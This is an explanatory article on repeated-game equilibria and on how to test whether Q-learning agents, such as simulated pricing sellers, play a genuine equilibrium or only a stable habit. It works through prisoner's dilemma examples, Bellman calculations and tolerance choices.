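# How to tell whether learned multi-agent policies play an equilibrium or only a stable habit

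## What is an equilibrium in a repeated game, and how do agents learn policies for one?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs, called agents, in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has earned more. The environment is often a repeated game, in which the same agents face the same choice repeatedly and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Trained agents in such games frequently settle into steady cooperation. Economists have paid most attention to the case where simulated sellers learn to keep their prices high without being told to collude.

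Two agents that have cooperated in each of the last hundred thousand rounds may be doing so for either of two reasons. Each may be ready to retaliate strongly enough to make defection unprofitable, or defection may be very profitable and neither agent has tried it lately. A log of those rounds fits both explanations equally well. Researchers disagree about which one explains the high prices set by learned pricing agents. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, reported that their simulated sellers punish price cuts, and that the high prices therefore do not come from a "failure to optimize". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained the same kind of agents in the same simulated market and concluded that the prices last because no agent tries the profitable deviation. Understanding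 the disagreement requires a little game theory and some knowledge of how these agents learn.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game in which the problem arises. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who each maximise their own payoff in a single round both defect and get 1 each instead of 3. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) adds the condition that twice the payoff for mutual cooperation must exceed the sum of the two players' payoffs when only one defects. Here 6 exceeds 5, so the players cannot do better by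 taking turns exploiting each other.

A repeated game is a sequence of such rounds with no known last one. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) recall in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that when the prisoner's dilemma has a fixed final round instead, the only equilibrium is defection in every round. Players defect in the last round because no later play depends on it. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't lead to cooperation in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

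Theorists compare streams of payoffs using a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. They multiply a reward that arrives t rounds from now by δ^t. The factor measures patience, though it can also stand for the probability that the game continues for another round. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total, and a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10.

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives an agent's action in every state. In the full theory, the state is the entire history of play, which grows without limit. A program has finite storage, so designers usually let the agent base its action on only the last few rounds. With a memory of one round, the prisoner's dilemma has four states, and a policy is a list of four actions plus an opening move. In the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, where two sellers choose among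 15 prices, the same one-round memory gives 225 states.

Four policies with one-round memory recur throughout the literature. All of them open by cooperating.

| Policy | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only this agent defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
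| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Grim trigger never returns to cooperation after any defection. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, lists both as famous strategies for this game. Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats the agent's last action if it earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

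When any two of these policies play each other, both agents cooperate forever. After the opening, they visit only the state in the first column, where all four policies choose the same action. That state is on path, which means the agents reach it when everyone follows their policies. The other three states are off path, and the agents reach them only after a deviation or an error. The four policies differ only off path, so we cannot distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a grim punisher using a record of undisturbed cooperation, however long.

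### Best responses and kinds of equilibrium

An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most when all the other agents' policies are held fixed. Its best-response gain is how much more it would earn in total by switching to that policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to a rival that always cooperates is to defect in every round, which earns 50 in total at δ = 0.9. An agent that always cooperates with such a rival earns 30, so its best-response gain is 20.

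In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's best-response gain is zero. For agents with limited memory, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, define an equilibrium as a set of policies from which no agent can gain by switching to another policy with the same memory length. If every agent sees all past actions and the rivals' policies use that same memory length, no agent can gain by switching to a policy with a longer memory either, because the rivals' next moves depend only on the remembered state and older actions don't help predict them.

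The definition of Nash equilibrium considers only total payoffs from the start of play. Suppose a seller's policy is to respond to any price cut by a rival by pricing below its own cost forever. If the rival believes this threat, it keeps its price high, the first seller never has to carry out the threat, and neither seller can gain by changing its policy. The pair of policies is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But if the rival did cut its price, the first seller would lose money in every later period by carrying out the threat, and would do better with almost any other response.

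Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. It is a set of policies that forms a Nash equilibrium from every state, including states reached only after a deviation. Each agent must still be doing the best it can against the others' policies after a deviation, so a punisher must not gain by skipping the punishment. With bounded memory, only finitely many states need checking, and the one-shot deviation principle reduces the check to single-round deviations in each state.

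Learned policies seldom satisfy either definition exactly, so approximate equilibrium is often a more useful standard. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a stated small amount, called the tolerance, by changing its own policy. The label means little without the tolerance, because any set of policies is an approximate equilibrium if the tolerance is large enough. If an agent's total payoff is 30, most people would accept a possible gain of 0.3, which is one per cent of the payoff, but not a gain of 20.

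Self-confirming equilibrium drops the assumption that players know how the others would react. Each player responds optimally to beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play but may be wrong off it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) introduced the concept under that name. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) presents it as a model of where learning settles. If players observe only the actions that opponents actually take, they never receive evidence against a mistaken forecast of what an opponent would do after a deviation. For example, two players might keep cooperating because each expects harsh retaliation for defecting, and so never learn that neither would retaliate.

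### How punishment sustains cooperation, and why so many equilibria exist

The simplest arrangement that makes cooperation an equilibrium comes from *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). Players cooperate until someone deviates, then play the single-round equilibrium forever, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. A player who deviates gains 5 − 3 = 2 once and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. The loss is at least as large as the gain when δ is 0.5 or more. At δ = 0.9, deviating yields 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, compared with 30 for cooperating. At δ = 0.4, the threat fails because deviating yields about 5.7 and cooperating yields 5.

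This threat is credible because the punishment is itself an equilibrium, so nobody has to make a sacrifice to carry it out. Modica (2025) gives a short proof in lecture notes. If the others' future play does not depend on what a player does today, the player's best choice today is the best reply in the single round, so repeating the one-round equilibrium after every history is always subgame perfect. Fudenberg and Maskin remark that Friedman explicitly claimed only that his strategies form a Nash equilibrium, although they are also subgame perfect.

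A punishment can often be shorter than permanent reversion. Suppose that both players defect for two rounds after a deviation and then go back to cooperating. The deviator loses 2δ + 2δ², which exceeds the gain of 2 once δ is above about 0.62. So a finite punishment can deter deviation, but it requires somewhat more patience and more memory than permanent reversion. An agent that remembers a single round of the prisoner's dilemma cannot tell the first round of mutual defection from the second, so it cannot tell when to resume cooperating. This limit matters less in the pricing game because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, a rich set of states can substitute for a long memory. One price can mark the first step of a punishment and another price the second.

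In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) proved that simple strategy profiles can support any path of play that some subgame-perfect equilibrium can support. A simple profile needs only one path of intended play and one punishment path for each player. If a player deviates from whatever path is under way, everyone switches to that player's punishment path, which is the same for every deviation by that player. If the player then deviates from the punishment, it restarts. Abreu called the collection of punishments a penal code. An optimal penal code punishes each player with the equilibrium that is worst for that player.

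The harshest codes often combine a short severe phase with a return to cooperation, a shape that Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) describe as "stick and carrot". In the prisoner's dilemma, no punishment can be harsher than permanent defection, which already holds a player to 1 per round, the payoff it can always secure by defecting. In price competition, sellers can punish more harshly by driving prices below the one-round equilibrium. Such a price war also hurts the punisher, but the prospect of high prices afterwards gives it a reason to take part. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, restate the requirement as an inequality: at every point of every path, including the punishment paths, a player's immediate gain from deviating must not exceed its later loss from moving to its punishment path.

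Players may not carry out a punishment even if it is subgame perfect. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, observed that when punishing one player also hurts the others, they all have a reason to agree to skip the punishment after a defection. If they foresee that agreement, the threat no longer deters them. The objection is strongest for people who can talk. It is harder to apply to two programs with fixed policies and no way to make a new agreement, and the tests in use for learned policies generally check for nothing stronger than subgame perfection.

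When players can punish each other in this way, cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than their minimax payoff can arise in equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible; in the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium in all two-player games with discounting, and in larger games under an extra condition. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, building on work by Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, state a version for agents with finite memory, in which equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any such combination if the memory is long enough.

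Equilibria of the same repeated game can produce very different outcomes. If one player always cooperates while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting, their average payoffs are 1.5 and 4. Both exceed the mutual-defection payoff of 1, so with enough patience some equilibrium supports this pattern, and the exploited player goes along with it because refusing would lead to a worse outcome. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Among policies that remember only one round, Bertrand and colleagues list three symmetric ones that can form subgame-perfect equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. The list holds only under conditions on the payoffs and discount factor that not every prisoner's dilemma meets.

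Trained agents may earn payoffs that some equilibrium could produce without playing an equilibrium themselves. By the folk theorem, if agents are patient enough, equilibria can produce almost any feasible payoffs that give each agent more than the others can hold it to. To show that the agents are playing an equilibrium, a study has to show that their own policies form one, which depends on how the agents would act in states that their normal play never reaches.

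### Q-learning

Most of the evidence on learned cooperation comes from agents that use Q-learning. Such an agent keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then always choosing the action with the highest estimate. If the agent remembers only the previous round, its table for the prisoner's dilemma has 4 × 2 = 8 entries. In the baseline pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, each seller's table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

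In each round the agent looks up its current state, picks an action, receives a reward and sees the next state. It then revises the one entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + δ × highest entry in the next state's row]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.9, and the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation is 20. The agent defects, the rival cooperates, and the agent earns 5. The highest entry in the resulting state is 12. The new evidence is 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8, and the entry moves from 20 to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 15.8 = 19.58. The other seven entries do not change.

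An agent that always took the action with the highest entry might never find out that another action is better, so designers add random exploration. In the most common scheme, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the highest-valued (or "greedy") action. Calvano and colleagues set ε to e^(−βt) after t periods, so it starts at 1 and shrinks exponentially. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the value in the experiment they examine most closely, the agent picks at random about 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent of the time after a million. Over the whole run, random picks alone update each entry about 20 times on average. Once random picks become rare, the agents do nearly the same thing in every period and update only the entries on their path.

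Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the optimal policy for a single learner in a fixed environment, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state while the share of its choices made at random gradually falls to zero. In a fixed environment, the probabilities of rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action and never change. A rival with a fixed policy counts as a fixed environment, so in principle a Q-learner finds a best response to it.

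Even against a fixed rival, the condition about trying everything can fail. Usui and Ueda (2021) simulated a Q-learner playing against a fixed grim-trigger rival in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*. The learner explores, so it eventually defects, and from then on the rival always defects. The states in which the rival has just cooperated do not come up again. In their simulation, the learner still learned the right policy, but its values for those states differed from the theoretical ones.

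The guarantee fails with two learners because each agent is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. Early in training, when both pick at random, defecting earns an average of 3 per round and cooperating 1.5, and nothing an agent does affects the rival's next move. Bertrand and colleagues note that when both copies of the agent play fully at random, the only solution to the equation that Q-learning tries to solve is to always defect. As exploration fades, the rival starts to react to past moves, and the value of each action shifts. The table then mixes evidence about several of the rival's past policies, most of which it no longer plays. Calvano and colleagues say that nothing guarantees in advance that several Q-learners will settle down, or that what they settle on will be a Nash equilibrium, so one has to check both after training.

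### Stable habits

A stable habit is behaviour that learning no longer changes, although at least one agent could gain materially by deviating. A constructed example, again with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, shows how Q-learning can get stuck in one. An agent has been cooperating with its rival for a long time. Its Q-table entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation is 30, which is correct. Its entry for defecting in that state is 14, which was correct when the rival answered any defection with permanent defection. But late in the exploration phase the rival's policy drifted, and the rival would now cooperate whatever happened. A single defection followed by a return to cooperation would bring 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, and permanent defection would bring 50. The agent keeps cooperating because 30 is more than 14, and the entry of 14 is not updated while it cooperates.

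One exploratory defection would not be enough to change it, because the entry for defecting would rise only from 14 to 15.8. If the value of the state that follows stays at 30, the agent needs to defect from mutual cooperation 21 times before that entry exceeds the entry for cooperating. An agent that has almost stopped exploring may never defect that many times.

The table in this example is like the beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium. Its estimates are right on the path of play and wrong off it, and following the table keeps the agents from correcting the errors. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest the same reading for their pricing agents, but as an interpretation rather than a theorem. Their caution seems right, because a habit can also rest on estimates that are wrong on the path itself, and such a habit is not a self-confirming equilibrium.

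"Stable" therefore describes the learning process, while "equilibrium" describes incentives, and neither implies the other. Learners can settle on policies from which an agent could gain by deviating. They can also drift away from equilibrium policies while exploration continues, because one agent's experiments change what the other learns. The usual criterion for ending training tests only for stability. Calvano and colleagues stop a session once each agent's greedy action in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. A pair of agents in a stable habit would meet that criterion as easily as a pair in equilibrium.

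## How can a frozen policy be tested for equilibrium?

In a game small enough for a computer to list every state, a short program can calculate exactly how much a trained agent would gain by switching to a best response. The calculation uses the two agents' policies, the payoffs and the discount factor, but no record of play. It takes the action each agent would choose in each state from the agents' Q-tables, but does not use the Q-values themselves, which are only estimates.

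### The exact calculation

The first step is to freeze both policies by switching off learning and exploration. Each policy is then a fixed list of actions, one for each state. The tester picks one agent to test and treats the other, its rival, as part of the environment. Since the rival's policy no longer changes, the current state and the agent's action determine what the agent earns and which state comes next. For example, if the rival plays grim trigger and the agent defects after a round of mutual cooperation, the agent earns 5 and the game moves to the state in which only the agent defected. The two-player game has become a Markov decision process, a problem with one decision-maker in an unchanging environment.

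The program then finds the largest total that any policy could earn from each state s, written V*(s). These totals satisfy the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of [reward from a in s + δ × V*(next state)]

The best total from a state is today's reward plus the discounted best total from the next state, using the action that makes this sum largest. If the rival's policy is random, the sum uses expected values. To solve the equation, the program starts with a guess of zero for every state, computes the right-hand side, uses the results as the new guesses, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most δ. At δ = 0.9, with no true value above 50, 81 sweeps bring every error below 0.01. In the pricing game, a sweep covers as many combinations of state and price as a seller's Q-table has entries, which takes very little computation.

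The next step is to compute the total that the agent earns from each state when both agents follow their frozen policies. Subtracting this total from V*(s) gives the agent's best-response gain from that state. The calculation must then be repeated for the other agent, because a pair of policies is in equilibrium only if neither agent can gain.

The starting states determine which kind of equilibrium the test covers. If both gains are zero from the states on path, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. If both are zero from every state, including those the agents never visit, it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues calculated the true value of each price given the rival's final policy, then compared each seller's choices with the best ones, both on path and in all states.

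The stable habit described earlier would fail this test because the Bellman equation gives the true value of defecting, 50, not the outdated 14 in that agent's Q-table.

In games with too many states to list, researchers train an extra agent to look for a profitable deviation. The gain it finds is only a lower bound on the gain from the best deviation.

### Why a longer memory gives no advantage

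The Bellman equation above considers only policies that use the same state as the rival. This is enough, because older rounds don't help an agent predict a rival that doesn't use them. Zhu and Lin (2026), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove more generally that if every rival's policy depends only on the last K rounds, then some policy that also uses only the last K rounds is a best response, even among policies that use the entire history. This best response can be deterministic even if the rivals randomise. If the rivals' memories differ in length, K is the longest of them.

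In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Zhu and Lin start the proof with an arbitrary policy that has unlimited memory. They build a replacement that uses only the last K rounds and chooses each action as often as the original does on average across all the older histories that could have preceded those rounds. The replacement reaches the same states and takes the same actions with the same probabilities in each round, so it earns the same total. A standard result about Markov decision processes then shows that some policy that never randomises and does not depend on the round number is at least as good.

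*Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) describes a 2012 proof by Press and Dyson for the prisoner's dilemma. They showed that a player with a short memory gets exactly the same score against any long-memory strategy as it would against some short-memory strategy.

So four states are enough to rule out every possible deviation against a rival with one-round memory, provided the rival is a single, known policy. If the rival is instead drawn at random from a collection of trained policies before play starts, and the agent isn't told which one it faces, older rounds become useful evidence. For example, the agent would want to remember that its rival once let a defection pass. Zhu and Lin show that finding a best response in this setting is as hard as solving a class of planning problems with hidden information, and may not be computable. A study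 with a thousand trained pairs can therefore test each pair exactly and quickly, but it can't replace those tests with one exact test against a random member of the population.

### Four pairs that cooperate

Pairs that play identically can get different results on this test, as the four policies introduced earlier show. In each pair below, both agents use the same policy. All four pairs cooperate in every round, so every agent earns 30 at δ = 0.9.

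Against **grim trigger**, the best deviation is to defect forever, which is worth only 14, as in the earlier calculation for permanent reversion. In the three off-path states, the rival will defect forever, so following grim trigger earns 10, while cooperating for one round first would earn 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Neither agent can gain by deviating in any state, so the pair is subgame perfect.

A tit-for-tat rival copies the agent's last move, so the most the agent can earn from then on depends only on that move. After cooperating, it can earn 30. After defecting, its best course is to cooperate, accept 0 for one round, and return to mutual cooperation, which is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. Defecting from mutual cooperation can therefore earn at most 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3. This is slightly less than 30, so two tit-for-tat policies form a Nash equilibrium.

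Tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect. If one agent defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. The two then take turns defecting in every later round. The agent that punishes the mistake earns alternating payoffs of 5 and 0, worth 5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 26.3. If it ignored the mistake and cooperated, both agents would cooperate from then on and it would earn 30. *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics of Strategic Games* (2017) uses the same alternation as its example of a Nash equilibrium that fails subgame perfection. The loss is much larger after both agents have defected. Under tit-for-tat they then defect forever, which is worth 10 to each, whereas an agent that kept cooperating would earn 0 once and 3 in every later round, worth 27.

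**Win-stay lose-shift.** After the agent defects on a cooperating rival, the rival defects in the next round. If the agent defects in that round too, both have made the same move, so the rival cooperates again. An agent that always defects therefore alternates between earning 5 and 1, for a discounted return of 5.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 31.05. The single round of mutual defection is slightly too weak a punishment to keep this return from exceeding 30, so the pair is not a Nash equilibrium.

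**Always cooperate.** Permanent defection earns 50, as before, so the pair is nowhere near equilibrium.

| Matched pair | Best total after defecting from mutual cooperation | Gain on path | Largest gain from any state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 14 | 0 | 0 | Subgame perfect |
| Tit-for-tat | 29.3 | 0 | 17 | Nash, not subgame perfect |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 31.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Not Nash |
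| Always cooperate | 50 | 20 | 20 | Not Nash |

These results are specific to this game, and changing the payoffs can reverse them. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* solves the Bellman equations for all sixteen deterministic policies with one-round memory and gives the general conditions for equilibrium. Write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Two grim triggers are optimal against each other in every state when δ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5 here. For win-stay lose-shift the threshold is (T − R)/(R − P), which is 2/2 = 1 with the usual payoffs, so no δ below 1 is high enough. If T were 4 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a defection followed by the prescribed round of mutual defection would then be worth 4 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2,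 less than the 30 from continued cooperation, and the pair would be subgame perfect.

Grim trigger does not pass in every game either. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) presents a game in which two grim triggers are in equilibrium as long as nobody deviates, but not after a deviation. So even when a learned policy resembles a familiar strategy, we still need to calculate whether it is in equilibrium in the game being tested.

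### One-shot deviations

The one-shot deviation principle makes it possible to check subgame perfection without solving for a best response. A pair of policies is subgame perfect if and only if, in every state, neither agent can gain by choosing a different action once and then returning to its policy. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) proves its equilibrium results this way, by sorting the possible histories into a few states and checking each one.

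Checking single deviations is enough because if a plan that departs from the policy in several rounds is profitable, some single departure is too. With discounting, rewards in the distant future hardly count, so some plan with only finitely many departures must also be profitable. If the last departure in that plan isn't profitable on its own, the agent can drop it and lose nothing. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single profitable departure. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) notes that the standard proof for infinite games needs an assumption about payoffs that amounts to discounting beyond some point. The games used to train Q-learners satisfy this assumption.

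The profitable deviation may come late in the plan, in a state that the agents would never otherwise reach. Checking single deviations only on the path of play can therefore miss a profitable plan. For example, suppose an agent that always cooperates faces a rival that plays win-stay lose-shift. Both cooperate forever, and the agent earns 30.

If a tester forces the agent to defect once and then lets it follow its own policy, the agent earns 5 in that round. The rival, having earned 0, switches to defection. The agent goes back to cooperating, so the rival earns 5 and keeps defecting, and the agent earns 0 in every later round. Its total is 5 instead of 30. But an agent that went on defecting would earn 31.05, because its second defection brings the rival back to cooperation. The test would therefore mislead an observer into concluding that the rival punishes defection harshly and that the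 agent is right to cooperate.

The deviation loses so much because of the agent's own reaction to it. In the state where the agent has cooperated and the rival has defected, always cooperating is worth 0. Defecting once and then returning to the policy would earn 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. A full one-shot check would reveal this gain of 28, but a check confined to mutual cooperation would show only the loss of 25.

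This matters for the dispute over pricing agents because of how they are often tested. A common experiment forces one seller to cut its price for a single period, then lets both sellers follow their policies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the forced cut usually lost money in their trained pairs, even though a best response would have made money.

### How small losses add up

A best-response gain is a total over the whole future. It is often useful to know how much of it comes from each decision. Define the loss in a state as the amount by which the agent's chosen action falls short of the best action, assuming that the agent plays optimally afterwards:

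loss(s) = V*(s) − [reward from the agent's action in s + δ × V*(next state)]

The loss is never negative, and it is zero when the agent's action is a best one. Now let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states that the agent visits under its own policy, and let r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on be its rewards. In round t the loss is V*(sₜ) − rₜ − δV*(sₜ₊₁). Multiply it by δᵗ and add up the first few rounds:

loss(s₀) + δ loss(s₁) + δ² loss(s₂) = V*(s₀) − r₀ − δr₁ − δ²r₂ − δ³V*(s₃)

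Every value between the first and the last has cancelled. The value left at the end shrinks towards zero as more rounds are added, because its discount factor does. In the limit, the right-hand side is the best possible total minus the total that the agent earns, which gives the identity

best-response gain from s₀ = the sum, over all rounds t, of δᵗ × loss(sₜ)

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the performance difference lemma. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states it for tasks with a fixed number of steps and credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

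For two agents that always cooperate, V* is 50 in every state. Cooperating once and playing optimally afterwards is worth 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48, so cooperating loses 2 in each round, and the total gain from deviating is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. In the win-stay lose-shift pair, cooperating once and then playing optimally is worth about 30.95, compared with 31.05 for playing optimally from the start. The loss is roughly 0.105 per round, which gives a total discounted gain of 1.05 from deviating.

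When the loss is the same in every round, the total gain is 1/(1 − δ) times the loss in one round. The multiplier is 10 at δ = 0.9 and 20 at δ = 0.95, the discount factor in the baseline pricing experiments. So an agent can look almost optimal at every decision and still give up a considerable part of what it could earn. A learning algorithm may also have trouble improving such an agent, because the difference between the two actions in any one state is small compared with the values being estimated.

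A second version of the identity uses the agent's own later behaviour instead of optimal behaviour. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it with the same cancelling sum. At each state the best response would visit, this version compares taking the best response's action once and then returning to the agent's policy with following the agent's policy throughout. The discounted sum of these one-shot gains and losses is again the best-response gain.

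A one-period experiment can miss a profitable longer deviation. Suppose an agent always cooperates against win-stay lose-shift. Along the path of permanent defection, its one-shot changes in value alternate between −25 and +28. With a discount factor of 0.9, each pair of rounds contributes −25 + 0.9 × 28 = 0.2, so the total discounted gain from permanent defection is 0.2/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.05. A one-period experiment misses this gain because it measures only the first −25.

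*Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* (Ju and Lan, 2024) uses this form to bound the best-response gain without computing a best response. The gain from a state is at least the largest one-shot gain in that state, and at most 1/(1 − δ) times the largest one-shot gain in any state. For the win-stay lose-shift pair, a single defection followed by a return to the policy is worth 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 30.2, which is 0.2 more than the 30 from continued cooperation. No state has a larger one-shot gain, so the best-response gain from mutual cooperation is between 0.2 and 2. If the largest one-shot gain in any state is zero, so is the upper bound, which proves the one-shot deviation principle for these games.

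The difference between the two versions affects how to read a published figure. Calvano and colleagues report a Q-loss, which is the payoff an agent forfeits by not playing a best response, expressed as a percentage. Their starting equation assumes optimal play in later rounds, but they say they obtained the true Q-values from a system of linear equations, which suggests that they held the agent's later actions fixed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the Q-loss the second way, as the value of changing one action on path and then returning to the agent's own policy. If they are right, an on-path Q-loss of zero would not establish a Nash equilibrium. The agent that always cooperates against win-stay lose-shift would have a Q-loss of zero but could still gain 1.05.

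### Choosing a tolerance

Few learned policies have gains of exactly zero. In the pricing game, sellers can choose only from a grid of prices, and Calvano and colleagues found that many of their agents missed the best price because they chose the grid point just above the ideal price when the one just below was better, or the reverse. Such a small miss is hardly evidence that the high prices result from ignorance. Anyone applying the test must therefore state how large a gain still counts as approximate equilibrium, and two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same policies if they measure the gain differently.

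The test result depends heavily on which states are included. Tit-for-tat has a gain of exactly zero on path but a gain of 17 after mutual defection. Win-stay lose-shift fails the exact Nash test, but its gain is at most 1.05 in any state. With a tolerance of 1.5, or five per cent of the cooperative total, win-stay lose-shift would count as approximately subgame perfect and tit-for-tat would not. The on-path gain is the relevant one for explaining why agents keep cooperating when nothing disturbs them. The off-path gains matter for deciding whether their punishments are credible, and there the tit-for-tat pair has a problem that the win-stay lose-shift pair doesn't have.

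An average over states can hide a large gain in one of them. If an agent could gain 20 in one of 225 states and nothing in the others, its average gain would be about 0.09. As Ju and Lan point out, a small average is necessary but not sufficient for the gain to be small in every state. Subgame perfection is a condition on every state, so anyone claiming approximate subgame perfection should report the largest gain in any state. The average is still informative, particularly when the worst state could arise only after an extremely unlikely series of errors.

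A gain expressed as a percentage of total profit depends partly on how profitable the business would be anyway. For two agents that always cooperate, the gain of 20 is 67 per cent of the 30 that each earns. Adding 10 to every payoff in the game changes nobody's incentives and leaves the gain at 20, but that is now only 15 per cent of the 130 that each agent earns. Dividing by the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection avoids this problem. That difference is 30 − 10 = 20 with or without the added constant, so the gain is 100 per cent for the always-cooperate pair and about 5 per cent for the win-stay lose-shift pair. In a pricing game, the equivalent would be to divide by the difference between monopoly and competitive profits, which Calvano and colleagues already use to express how collusive an outcome is.

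The most misleading choice is to divide the loss from one decision by the value of the entire future. For the always-cooperate pair, this gives 2/50, or 4 per cent, whereas the total gain is 20/50, or 40 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one is a poor guide to what the agent could earn by changing its policy. At δ = 0.95, a one-decision loss of 1 per cent in every round adds up to a total gain of 20 per cent. Multiplying the total gain by 1 − δ is safer because it gives a per-round figure that can be compared directly with what the agent earns in a round. For the always-cooperate pair, that figure is 2, against a payoff of 3.

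### Adding small errors

Assuming that agents occasionally make mistakes brings off-path states into the test without giving them all equal weight. In each round, each agent has a small probability of taking an action it didn't intend. Every state can then arise, and states that are easier to reach by mistake get more weight. The program solves the same Bellman equation with these errors included, so the best response is subject to them too.

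With an error rate of 1 per cent and δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat agents that start from mutual cooperation each earn about 29.04. The best response is always to try to cooperate, which earns about 29.63. The gain, which was zero on path, is now about 0.6, or roughly 2 per cent of an agent's total, because the agents sometimes fall into cycles of retaliation that forgiveness would end. Two grim triggers still have a gain of zero, but each earns about 26.9 instead of 30, since the first error usually ends cooperation for good. The error test thus separates a policy's credibility from its ability to cope with mistakes. Grim trigger is credible but copes badly with mistakes, while tit-for-tat calls for a punishment that an agent would rather not carry out.

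*Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) works out the best responses among all sixteen deterministic one-round policies when errors are extremely rare. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by 1, and players maximize their undiscounted long-run average payoff. Over an unlimited horizon, even very rare errors cause two tit-for-tat agents to spend a quarter of their time in each of the four states. The best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, and the best response to that is to always defect. Only three policies are best responses to themselves: always defect, win-stay lose-shift when c is below 1/2, and grim trigger when c is above 1/3.

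Without errors, a sufficiently patient grim-trigger pair is always subgame perfect in this game. The condition on grim trigger arises because, with one-round memory, an error can restart cooperation. If the agent keeps cooperating, the rival will eventually cooperate by mistake, and the two then cooperate until the next error. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that an agent following this plan spends about a third of its time in mutual cooperation. It loses c in nearly every round, so it averages 1/3 − c, which beats the near-zero payoff of permanent defection if c is below 1/3. At δ = 0.9 the plan is useless, because with a 1 per cent error rate the agent would wait about 100 rounds for the rival's mistake.

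The same policy can therefore pass or fail depending on how patient the agents are relative to how often they err. The natural discount factor to use is the one from training, since it is part of the objective the agent was trained to maximise. The error rate has no such obvious value, but repeating the test at several rates, from zero up to the rate of random exploration late in training, shows whether the result depends on it.

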